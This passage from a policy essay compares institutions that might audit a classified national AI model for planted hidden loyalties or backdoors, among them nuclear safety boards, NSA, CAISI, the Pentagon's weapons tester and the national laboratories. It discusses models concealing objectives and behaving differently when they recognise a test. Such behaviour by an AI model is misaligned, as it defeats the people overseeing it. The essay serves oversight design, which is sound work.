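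Meanwhile the board lost its three-member quorum when the chair's retirement in January 2025 left two members. Acting chair Thomas Summers finished his term that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Congress had made such vacancies more likely. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the law that strengthened the board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired.

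The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the nuclear board can offer little more than informal advice. Some Energy Department officials then cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering the board's requests. As of November 2026, the White House had not nominated enough members for a quorum. The nuclear board lost its quorum without any dismissals, unlike the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which lost its quorum when the president dismissed three members.

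The government could more easily refuse requests from a board for a national model, because letters about a classified model would be secret. The nuclear board publishes its letters, so reporters and people living near the plants can see what the department is refusing. The nuclear board must also report to Congress twice a year on every denied request. Congress should apply the same rule to an AI board and require a public count of the refusals.

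### Binding power and mere advice

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, is closer to the board that Hastings-Woodhouse wants. Like the nuclear safety board, it has five members whom the president appoints, but it also makes binding rules and decides whether a reactor may operate. A company that withholds documents from the commission risks not getting its license, whereas the Energy Department can withhold documents from the safety board and carry on working.

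The commission inherited the regulatory half of the Atomic Energy Commission when a 1974 law broke that body up, according to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). But the weapons plants stayed with an agency that both runs and regulates them, and when Congress later gave them an outside overseer, it gave that overseer only an advisory role. The government accepted a weaker check on its own secret work than it imposed on private companies. A national model's leaders would probably ask for the same treatment.

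But binding power doesn't guarantee independence. Under a presidential order, the commission is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked whether the commission had properly considered the revisions' combined effect on safety and independent oversight. Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that the commission's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy while arguing that rising demand for electricity requires faster licensing. A board for a national model would likewise hear that competition with China requires faster approval.

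The Manhattan Project shows what happens when scientists can only advise. In 1945 the government set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on atomic energy. A panel of four physicists advised the committee, but they weren't full members and nobody had to follow their recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that officials created the panel partly to appease scientists who were worried about using the bomb first and starting an arms race. All four had leading roles in building the bomb, and they endorsed its use against Japan. Many of their colleagues disagreed, and some signed a petition to Truman, which went up through the project's chain of command and never reached him.

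### Choosing the experts

A national project might hire many of the people who know most about frontier models, and AI companies would employ most of the rest. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting members from nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and people who have tested defense technology. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, and most defense testers have worked for the Pentagon or its contractors. The nonprofits are more independent, but they are small and depend on AI companies for access to models.

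A distinguished publication record isn't enough either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Their familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how they saw the risk. A rule about who counts as an expert would therefore partly determine how cautious the board is.

Someone's ability to find hidden objectives is easier to test. The board could ask job candidates to find a loyalty planted in a model. Such a test would favor skill over reputation or opinions about AI. Members and senior staff should have to sell any shares in AI companies and, as suggested for congressional staff, be barred from later jobs in the program.

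The Constitution limits who can appoint the board's members. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't appoint officials who enforce the law, although it can appoint people who only investigate and report. The leaders of both parties in Congress could therefore choose the members of a board that only inspected the model, but the president would generally need to appoint the members if the board could block it.

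Limits on party membership protect such a board less than they seem to. They stop a president from appointing too many allies but don't force the president to appoint anyone else. The Postal Service's board may have no more than five governors from one party, yet *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* (Heckman and Wagner, 2026) reported that the administration had submitted only Republican nominees by July 2026. The nuclear board's rules have the same gap. A president could fill three of the five seats with members of one party, leave the other two empty, and have a lawful quorum.

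Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority could close this gap if the law based it on all the board's seats, including empty ones. If a model needed four votes on a five-seat board with no more than three members from any party, at least one member from outside the president's party would have to approve it. Empty seats would delay the model instead of weakening the board. The president could still look for a friendly independent, but the Senate could object.

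### Where the board would get its facts

Part-time members could keep their university jobs, which would make recruitment easier, but they would have little time to examine a model themselves. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, they would depend on two teams inside the project. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and an audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse wants both teams to be separate from the people managing the risks, but a director who had planted a loyalty in the model could still influence both.

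The nuclear board has had its own experts. In 2019 about 65 of its 90 staff did technical work, and by 2020 it had resident inspectors at five of the ten sites it oversaw. Its staff can also follow up on workers' reports. After workers at Pantex complained about how the plant checked the quality of safety components, the board investigated and found 19 opportunities for improvement.

Nevada was one of the sites without a resident inspector in 2020, and five of the eight denials in the board's July 2026 report concerned Nevada. This may be a coincidence, because the site also hosts some of the most sensitive experiments. But when a board relies on remote reports, an official can cut off much of its information by taking it off a mailing list. Inspectors in the building would at least notice new equipment or worried engineers.

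A board for a national model could have part-time members if it also had a full-time chair and about 20 full-time technical staff, two of them stationed at the program. That staff would be large enough for the 14-person review described earlier, with a few people left to check updates. At the same assumed rate of $1,500 a day, 20 people working 250 days would cost $7.5 million a year. The board should hire its own staff, since experts on loan from the program would have to go back to it.

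### Who would check the board?

A board that can stop a national model is powerful too. Its members might block a model for political reasons, or approve one because they hoped to work for the program later. They might also fail to work together. GAO says that earlier assessments of the nuclear board reported that it had become less effective, largely because of dysfunctional relationships among its members.

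The nuclear board has an inspector general, and GAO reviews its management. These auditors can identify problems but not always fix them. In late 2025 the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) discussed the board's empty seats under the first challenge on its list, but it couldn't nominate anyone to fill them. For an AI board, auditors should also check whether members had conflicts of interest and whether staff did the tests they reported. Every member should have the right to send a dissent directly to congressional leaders of both parties, so that a majority couldn't suppress a warning.

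None of this would show how well the board could find hidden loyalties. To measure that, a separate team at GAO could occasionally give the board's staff a test model with a planted loyalty, without telling them which models were tests. If the staff found nine out of ten, and never flagged a clean model, a clean report would reduce the estimated chance of a hidden loyalty from, say, 10% to about 1%. Real loyalties might be harder to find than planted ones, so the true figure would probably be higher. But if the staff found only two out of ten, Congress would know not to trust the board's approvals.

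## Could another agency's red team do it?

A new board would need a statute, a secure building and several Senate confirmations before it could test anything. Other agencies already employ cleared staff who attack systems and report what breaks. The president could send one of these teams into a national program next week, and the program's leaders would struggle to object on security grounds, but the president could also withdraw the team a week later.

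### What makes a team independent

A red team plays the enemy. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which some American officers took the Soviet side. In a 1997 military exercise called Eligible Receiver, NSA staff posing as hostile hackers broke into Pentagon networks within days, using publicly available tools. A red team examining a national model would try to make the model reveal any hidden objective, and would need the same access as any other reviewer.

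A program's own red team may be very good at finding accidental flaws, but it is little use against the program's director, who sets its budget and decides its members' promotions. A team from another agency gets its money and promotions elsewhere, and can report to its own superiors before the program sees a draft. Rivalry also helps, because an agency that lost the contest to run the national model might be motivated to look for its faults.

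One way to judge a team's independence is to find the lowest-ranking official who commands both the team and the program. The team can investigate people below that official fairly freely, but nobody should rely on it to investigate that official or anyone higher up.

### The NSA as tester and customer

The NSA has the most obvious qualifications. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technical experts considering government work, describes the agency as having one of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent. The NSA's director also heads Cyber Command and is responsible for the security of classified and military networks. The agency's AI Security Center works with companies to protect frontier models, and the June memorandum on military and intelligence AI lists joint red-team exercises among the activities the center could carry out with them.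 NSA staff also have the clearances a national program would require.

But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the 2026 executive order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the director's control, because the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency help develop the benchmark, though the director still makes the final decision. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models first, with cleared agencies still making the final decision.

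Companies have a related complaint. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a developer may refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the label, which is based on a test that the developer can't see or contest (Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*). That is unfair to the company, but a secret standard would be worse in a review of a national model, because a member of Congress who heard that the model had passed wouldn't know what the test required. The NSA could define an "undisclosed aim" so narrowly that a preference for one official didn't count. Someone other than the tester should therefore write the criteria, and the intelligence committees should see them before the test begins.

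The NSA also wants to use the models it would be testing. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. That access could mean anything from using a company's service to testing a model's security. But the agency was reportedly already trying out Anthropic's Mythos, to test the defenses of American military networks and to judge how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Under the June memorandum, agencies must get the most advanced models to national security staff without delay. A tester that wants the model and is under pressure to deploy it has a reason to finish quickly and to treat a suspicious result as a nuisance.

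Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls. A national model would spare the agency such interruptions, so the NSA is a likely customer for one and perhaps a likely owner. If the NSA ran the program, its red team would no longer be an outside team, but it would still be the best place to find people who know how a foreign intelligence service might have planted a backdoor.

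### The civilian testers

OpenAI and others argued in 2026 that a civilian agency should evaluate frontier models. The existing one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most writing uses the older name.

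CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, and it tests some companies' models before release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a small office with some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). CAISI's funding this year is about $15 million, so one review at the illustrative price of $1.5 million would use a tenth of it.

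The public record contains little about classified testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the center to lead "unclassified evaluations" of commercial systems and to coordinate with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on tests. Horizon reports that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. That collaboration could include secret work, but the report doesn't establish that CAISI's staff have ever examined a model on a classified network. They might need new clearances and secure computers before starting.

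NIST assigns CAISI to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The published list of CAISI's duties has no equivalent for American systems, including models that the American government built. CAISI's staff would probably know how to search such a model, but someone would need to order them to do it.

Events in 2026 make it hard to imagine CAISI giving an administration unwelcome news. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

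In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. Officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, wanted a pause while agencies put the executive order into effect. They worried that people might use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The worry had some basis, since a detailed account of what a model can attack might help an attacker. CAISI was expected to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

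Objections also came from the president's own party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The halt was only partial, since NIST later listed joint work with the UK AI Security Institute and assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the latter released in August. Still, the episode shows how easily officials can stop an evaluator from telling the public what it found. A finding about a classified model would not have been public anyway, so nobody outside would notice if officials suppressed it.

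CAISI also lacks influence over decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export controls took the model offline, but Transformer found that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among people close to the president. No agency or company has to act on CAISI's findings. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, they credited the British testers with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. The comparison is crude because companies choose what to publish, but it suggests that CAISI might find more with more money.

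### The Pentagon's weapons tester

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is a better precedent than either. Congress created the post in 1983 because the military services were testing their own weapons badly and Congress wasn't learning the results. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* mentions two of the failures that led to its creation: the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in combat.

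The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets out the director's position. The president appoints the director, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The director and staff are independent of every Pentagon official who buys weapons. They may see all department records the director considers necessary, which reverses the usual need-to-know rule by letting the tester decide what access is needed. They may also send observers to any operational test. The president can remove the director but must give Congress the reasons.

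The U.S. Code also gives the director control over the timing of tests and production. A major weapons program can't begin operational testing (trials under realistic combat conditions) until the director approves its test plan and the money for it. The program pays for the tests, so it can't shift the cost to the tester. The contractor's employees can help run the trials only in support roles they would also have in combat. Afterwards, the director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective. The Pentagon can't make its final decision on full production until the defense secretary and the congressional committees have that report.

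The committees must receive the same text as the secretary, who may attach comments but can't change it. This is probably the most useful idea in the law for anyone designing a review of a national model, because the secretary couldn't lawfully soften a finding of secret loyalty before it reached Congress.

The office delayed the Pentagon's approval of the F-35 fighter program but didn't keep the aircraft out of use. The Pentagon had planned to decide on full production in 2019, but the agreed tests included trials in a simulator that wasn't ready, and the decision slipped to March 2024. Few offices of that size could delay a decision on the Pentagon's most expensive weapon for more than four years. By then, though, Lockheed Martin had built nearly 1,000 of the aircraft, and American pilots had been flying them in combat since 2018.

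The law itself allows that gap. The Pentagon may put a weapon into operational use before the final decision on production, and the director then has to report only as soon as practicable. The law blocks full production only when the report is missing, not when it is bad. For a fighter, the rule still limits the damage, because building hundreds more takes years. But once a model's weights exist, an agency can copy them to another server in hours, so a rule tied to full production would take effect too late. The report would have to come before anyone relied on the model.

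The law would need other changes as well. It is about testing whether weapons and equipment work in combat, and a model secretly loyal to a general could easily pass that test. The director can designate a program as "major" and might try to bring a Pentagon model under the law that way. But the director's right to see records covers only the Defense Department, so it would give no access to a model that the Energy Department or the CIA controlled.

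### How the Pentagon shrank its own tester

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

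The authorized civilian positions listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 before the order, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites the same audit for a starting figure of 126, so the size of the cut depends on what one counts. The office's cybersecurity assessment team, its closest equivalent to a red team for software, fell from ten positions to five and then recovered to nine. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though GAO found that several factors contributed.

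The remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know. Hegseth's order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that managed the Pentagon's raw test data. For about two months, staff had trouble overseeing programs because they couldn't access the central collection of that data. The changes also reduced their access to secure rooms, which made classified work harder. A reviewer of an AI model could lose access to evidence in the same way if a contractor held the only copy of the training data.

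The office's coverage is weakest for classified and fast-tracked programs. In February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a route that skips many of the usual steps in buying weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staff warned the services could choose such routes to avoid testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of classified programs. A national model would probably be both secret and urgent, so its leaders could use either secrecy or urgency as an excuse to avoid the office's oversight.

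The public also lost access to the results. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported the end of public reports in August. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress but doesn't expressly require the Pentagon to post it online. The members of Congress argued that the reports had been intended for publication for more than 40 years.

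Congress had already required by law that the director have "sufficient professional staff". Hegseth cut the office anyway, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts. In its defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress also required the secretary to request enough money for the director's duties. The director was still independent of weapons buyers on paper, but that didn't protect the office from the secretary, who commands both the office and the programs it tests.

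### Whose loyalty could such a team find?

The same check of the organization chart works for all three teams. The answer depends on who owns the national model.

| Owner of the model | Lowest official over an NSA team | Over a CAISI team | Over a DOT&E team |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | NSA director | President | Defense secretary |
| Another part of the Pentagon | Defense secretary | President | Defense secretary |
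| Energy Department | President | President | President |

On paper, CAISI is the best placed of the three to examine a military model, even though it is the smallest and has no right to demand anything. The NSA has the skills and DOT&E has the legal powers, but both are in the department most likely to want the model. In May, White House officials were discussing a framework that would have put the Pentagon in charge of safety testing for AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. That would make sense for a chatbot in a state tax office, but it would be a poor arrangement for a model that the Pentagon had trained itself.

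The president appears in every row of the chart, which understates the reach of the president's staff. The White House, not the head of NIST, removed CAISI's director, and the national cyber director doesn't run the Commerce Department. So if the model is loyal to the president or a close aide, borrowing a team from another agency doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An official who expected the test to cause trouble could also just not order it.

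An agency team is more useful against a loyalty planted by anyone else. The NSA would be the natural choice if a foreign service had corrupted the training data. If a contractor had trained the model to favor its own products or hide its failures, an outside team would be better than the program's own, because the result might embarrass the officials who chose the contractor. An agency team would be most valuable against a loyalty to the program's own director. A president has good reason to fear a model that secretly obeys a subordinate. The director could obstruct a team from another department but couldn't fire it, and the president could order the program to give the team access.

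This also affects how much a clean report should reassure readers. Suppose the suspicion of a hidden loyalty is 10%, with 7 percentage points concerning foreign services, contractors and program managers, and 3 concerning the president or close aides. Suppose an agency team would find and report 60% of the first kind but only 10% of the second, and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the total suspicion to about 5.8%, but nearly half of what remains concerns the president's circle, up from 30% before the test. These numbers are invented, but a clean report from any team that is better at investigating subordinates than superiors will leave a larger share of the suspicion on the superiors.

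An agency team would work best as an early check, followed by a reviewer whom the president can't command. Two teams from different departments would be better than one, since a defense secretary who wanted a false result would then have to corrupt people in someone else's department. Congress should also copy the rule that gives it the tester's report word for word. The president could still cancel the review, but Congress would know that an expected report had never arrived.

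## Could the national laboratories do it?

The government already has a routine for getting second opinions on its nuclear warheads, which it can't fully test. Every year, the laboratories that designed the warheads report on whether the weapons would still work. Experts from rival laboratories challenge the findings, and cabinet secretaries must pass the reports to the president unedited. The same laboratories have the cleared staff and classified computers needed to review a national model, but they are also becoming large builders and users of AI.

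### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. Three of them work mainly on nuclear weapons. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the part of a warhead that explodes, and Sandia, which has sites in both states, engineers most of the rest. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency inside the department, oversees all three. It requested $32.8 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). About $4.6 billion of that is for the research program that includes assessing warheads, and the illustrative $1.5 million model review would cost about 0.03% of the program's amount.

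The president can't simply dismiss a scientist at Los Alamos, because the scientist works for a company, Triad National Security. But the company works for NNSA, which can choose another contractor when the contract ends. So the laboratories have only a little more independence from the White House than an agency's own red team has.

The national laboratories suit a model that the NSA or another part of the Pentagon owns, because only the president would be in charge of both the reviewers and the program. If the Energy Department owned the model, the energy secretary would be in charge of both.

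The laboratories wouldn't need much new equipment. Horizon notes that their supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

### How a laboratory vouches for a bomb it can't set off

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. In 1995, President Clinton ordered an annual report on whether the country's nuclear weapons were still safe and reliable without testing, and Congress later required the report by law. The law was section 2525 of title 50 until December 2025, when Congress moved it to title 10. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes the process, which takes about 14 months.

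It starts with evidence from real weapons. Technicians choose some at random, take them apart and test them. If they find a problem that needs more study, the laboratory opens an investigation into its cause and how many other weapons it affects.

Physicists also simulate the explosion, using software they have checked against the old test results. For each feature the weapon depends on, they estimate a margin *M*, the distance between its expected value and the value at which the weapon would fail. They also estimate the uncertainty *U* in that margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that part of the explosion must release at least 100 units of energy and the simulation predicts 130, give or take 10. Then *M/U* = 30/10 = 3, which is reassuring. If aging made the prediction uncertain by 35 units, the ratio would fall below 1, and the laboratory would have a reason to want a real test.

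Each laboratory then summarizes the evidence on its weapons, and a red team challenges the summary. The red team must include experts from both of the other laboratories, and some members are retired, which makes them harder to pressure. Members can interview employees without telling management first. But officials told GAO that red teams had no budget of their own and couldn't run experiments, so they could only question other people's data.

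Los Alamos and Livermore also assess each other's weapons separately. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how four Livermore teams examined the four weapon types for which Los Alamos was responsible. They briefed the Los Alamos director in August, in time for the director's report.

That report is the director's personal judgment. In it, the director must say whether an explosive test is necessary, summarize the red team's findings, and identify anything that made the weapons harder to assess. The commander who would use the weapons in a war writes a separate report, with advice from a group of mostly retired experts.

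The reports are due by December 1. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, the energy and defense secretaries must send them to the president by February 1 "without change", though they may add comments. The president must forward them to Congress by March 15. If the president doesn't, the laboratory directors and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees by March 30. A president who ignored the deadline would delay word to Congress by only about two weeks, provided the directors obeyed the law.

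The directors have some legal protection when they report bad news. The U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability* forbids anyone from taking action against a director for giving the president or Congress a professional view of the nuclear stockpile. Congress would have to extend this protection to cover views about AI models.

The rules on who sees the red team's work would also need to change. The red team reports to the laboratory's director, who includes only a summary in the report that goes to Congress. That may be enough when everyone wants to know whether a bomb works. In a review of a national model, the director could leave out a paragraph that named the president, so Congress should receive the red team's full text.

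### What the reviews have found

The annual reports to Congress are secret, so the public can see little of them. But GAO reported that the laboratories' technical reports had drawn attention to delays in inspecting weapons, caused partly by limited capacity at the Pantex plant.

More is public about the laboratories' other reviews. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) found that each laboratory took part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, roughly half of them entirely internal. In one case, Sandia's own reviewers missed a mathematical error in a safety signal that helps control a weapon's arming and firing. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had never worked on weapons systems, noticed the error, and the Air Force made changes.

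Los Alamos and Livermore also had different mathematical descriptions of how plutonium behaves. When they compared both with the data, they resolved some long-standing disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations. This worked because each laboratory had developed its own approach. If they had used the same one from the start, they would probably have made the same mistakes.

But a good review doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The National Academies heard of cases in which reviewers recommended a fix and the Air Force or Navy didn't make it, perhaps because of cost. The president isn't bound by the technical advice either. In May 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was no need to resume explosive testing, but he and the head of NNSA acknowledged that the president could still choose to (ExchangeMonitor, *Wright*, 2026).

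All the errors in these examples were honest mistakes. The designers wanted the weapon to work and gave reviewers their data in good faith. The examples are good evidence that rival experts catch mistakes, but weak evidence that they would catch a colleague who had planted a flaw and was hiding it.

### Why a model is harder to vouch for than a warhead

Warheads change slowly, and some designs have been in the stockpile for decades, but a program can retrain a model in days. If it released a new version every two weeks, it would release about 30 during one 14-month assessment, and the final report would describe a model no longer in use. The laboratories would need a permanent team to do the quick checks between full reviews.

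A warhead also has a written specification, in which the military states how large the explosion must be and what conditions the weapon must survive. The laboratories can compare their simulations with records of real explosions. Nobody has an equivalent standard for a model's loyalty. A reviewer could count how often a model favors one official, but experts haven't agreed on how much favoritism counts as failure, and reviewers can't calculate a margin without a failure point. The closest equivalent to the explosion records would be a collection of models with planted loyalties.

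Also, some models behave differently when they recognize a test, and plutonium doesn't.

A model is easier to examine than a warhead in one respect. Laboratories cannot explode a warhead to test it, but they can copy a model, run it a million times, retrain the copies, and try again with different questions. The National Academies concluded that explosive tests would have revealed few, if any, of the problems that reviewers found in warheads. Reviewers of a model could run as many trials as they need and have rival experts interpret the results.

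### Two laboratories, two reports

A version for AI could give the whole review to two laboratories separately. If the Pentagon owned the model, Los Alamos and Livermore would each receive the weights, the training data and everything else on the reviewer's list, and neither would see the other's work. Current law has a precedent in the "dual validation teams" that NNSA may create to assess another laboratory's warheads. Unlike the red teams, these teams must have access to all the relevant data and do their own calculations and experiments.

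After, say, 50 working days, each laboratory would submit a signed report that it could not change afterward. The reviewers would then meet to challenge each other's findings, and each could add a response. Congress would receive both reports word for word on the same day as the president.

The program's staff shouldn't attend that meeting. The National Academies would let weapons designers answer criticism before their customers hear it, because a 2000s design contest that skipped this step left deep resentment at both laboratories. This is fair to honest designers, but here it would give anyone who had planted a loyalty in the model time to prepare an excuse or destroy records. The program could correct factual errors after the reports were submitted.

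The second laboratory adds less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If each has a chance *q* of missing a hidden objective, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*). The table uses *q* = 42% because AuditBench's best overall detection rate was 58%. It also assumes a 10% chance, before any review, that the model has a hidden objective, and no false alarms.

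| Correlation between the laboratories' misses | Chance that both miss | Suspicion after two clean reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (fully independent) | 18% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 3.2% |
| 1 (identical mistakes) | 42% | 4.5% |

If both laboratories used the same published tools and the same commercial model to read the training data, they could make many of the same errors, and the second review would add little except cost. They should therefore develop their methods separately and use auditing models from different companies. Having two reviewers also increases false alarms. If each laboratory wrongly flagged 5% of clean models and their errors were independent, nearly 10% of clean models would be flagged by at least one of them. If the laboratories disagree, they should investigate together before anyone accuses the program.

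The calculation covers only technical mistakes. If NNSA's head told both directors to keep quiet, two laboratories would be no better than one.

Double reviews are also hard to sustain. In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams reassessed the W76, a submarine missile warhead, from the beginning. The government then replaced this method with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. A program racing China would soon ask for smaller reviews too, so the law should require both reviews for every new base model.

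### The laboratories' work on commercial models

The laboratories already have some experience testing AI for dangerous knowledge. In 2024, Anthropic began working with NNSA to find out whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A company can't test this well by itself, because its staff may not know which answers contain real secrets. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that NNSA and the laboratories had helped it build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In early tests, the filter was right 96% of the time.

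This work is a useful precedent for cooperation between cleared scientists and a model's developer. But the laboratories would have to hire people who study hidden objectives in AI models. Weapons scientists can recognize a correct bomb-making instruction because they know the physics, but that knowledge doesn't help them notice that a budget summary subtly favors one official.

The laboratories' role may grow anyway. The June memorandum on military and intelligence AI asks the energy secretary to support planning for new high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security. Horizon considers the three weapons laboratories possible sites for classified evaluations, especially if CAISI's role shrinks. Bills before Congress would also give the Energy Department a formal role in testing.

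### The Genesis Mission's conflict of interest

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to speed up science with AI. The Energy Department is building its shared computing platform, and more than 15 agencies and departments are involved. Its funding totals more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

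The money, more than $5 billion, will help turn the laboratories into AI developers. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, quotes the order that created the mission as calling for laboratory supercomputers "capable of supporting large-scale model training". The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that NNSA will focus on classified AI development.

Most of these models will probably be scientific tools, such as models that predict how alloys crack, which offer few opportunities to favor a politician. But a laboratory that trains large classified models would also be a natural place to build a national one, and it would then be reviewing its own work.

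The laboratories also depend on AI as users. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog, says that NNSA intends to use AI in every part of designing and producing warheads, and that Los Alamos and Livermore reported making some design calculations 20 times faster. A director responsible for delivering a warhead would not welcome a finding that took the best model out of service. Companies are involved too. Google DeepMind, for example, offered scientists at all 17 laboratories access to its scientific AI, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*.

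For warheads, the laboratories manage the builder's conflict of interest by having Los Alamos and Livermore assess each other's designs. This arrangement is harder to copy for Genesis. The Department of Energy's *models team fact sheet* describes teams of experts from all 17 laboratories building a shared library of models and agents, which could leave no uninvolved laboratory to act as reviewer. The National Academies had already reported concerns in 2015 that shared software and staff moving between Los Alamos and Livermore might weaken their independence.

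A separate review group at each laboratory would help if its members did no work for Genesis and used their own tools. This would be enough if the Pentagon owned the model. If NNSA built the national model, the head of NNSA would still control the budgets of both the reviewers and the builders, so Congress should assign the review to an organization outside NNSA.

### Would a Pentagon research center be more independent?

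The weapons laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are nonprofit, university-run or company-run bodies that do long-term technical work for a government sponsor. In October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed using some of the Pentagon's FFRDCs to assess frontier models under the June executive order. The Federation of American Scientists published the proposal, which also appears in its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

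Under Liu's plan, agencies would still write the classified benchmark. The Pentagon would then assign a center to test each model a company submitted. The center would work on isolated computers, keep complete logs, and report whether the model exceeded each threshold, fell short of it, or produced inconclusive results. The NSA's director would make the final decision, so the NSA would still both set the standard and judge whether models met it, but it would have to decide with an outside technical record on file.

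Liu suggests four candidates that already have secure buildings and cleared staff, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Liu roughly estimates that the work would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for an initial 15 to 30 evaluations a year. At that volume, each evaluation after the first year would cost $0.7–3.3 million, a range that includes the illustrative review's $1.5 million. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Pentagon's centers.

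The centers don't depend on AI developers for money. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, and Liu argues that the companies whose models they test therefore couldn't fund them. A center would lose no funding if it gave OpenAI or Google a bad result, which is an advantage over private auditors, who may need a company's goodwill to get the next contract.

For a national model, though, the sponsor may also be the developer. If the Pentagon trained the model, it would assign the review, pay for it and receive the report. The centers must also disclose their activities fully to their sponsor, so they couldn't investigate the sponsor's leaders in secret. Another Federation proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, praises such centers for objective analysis and for their "alignment with government priorities". A reviewer who found that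 the defense secretary had tampered with a model would have to choose between objectivity and that alignment.

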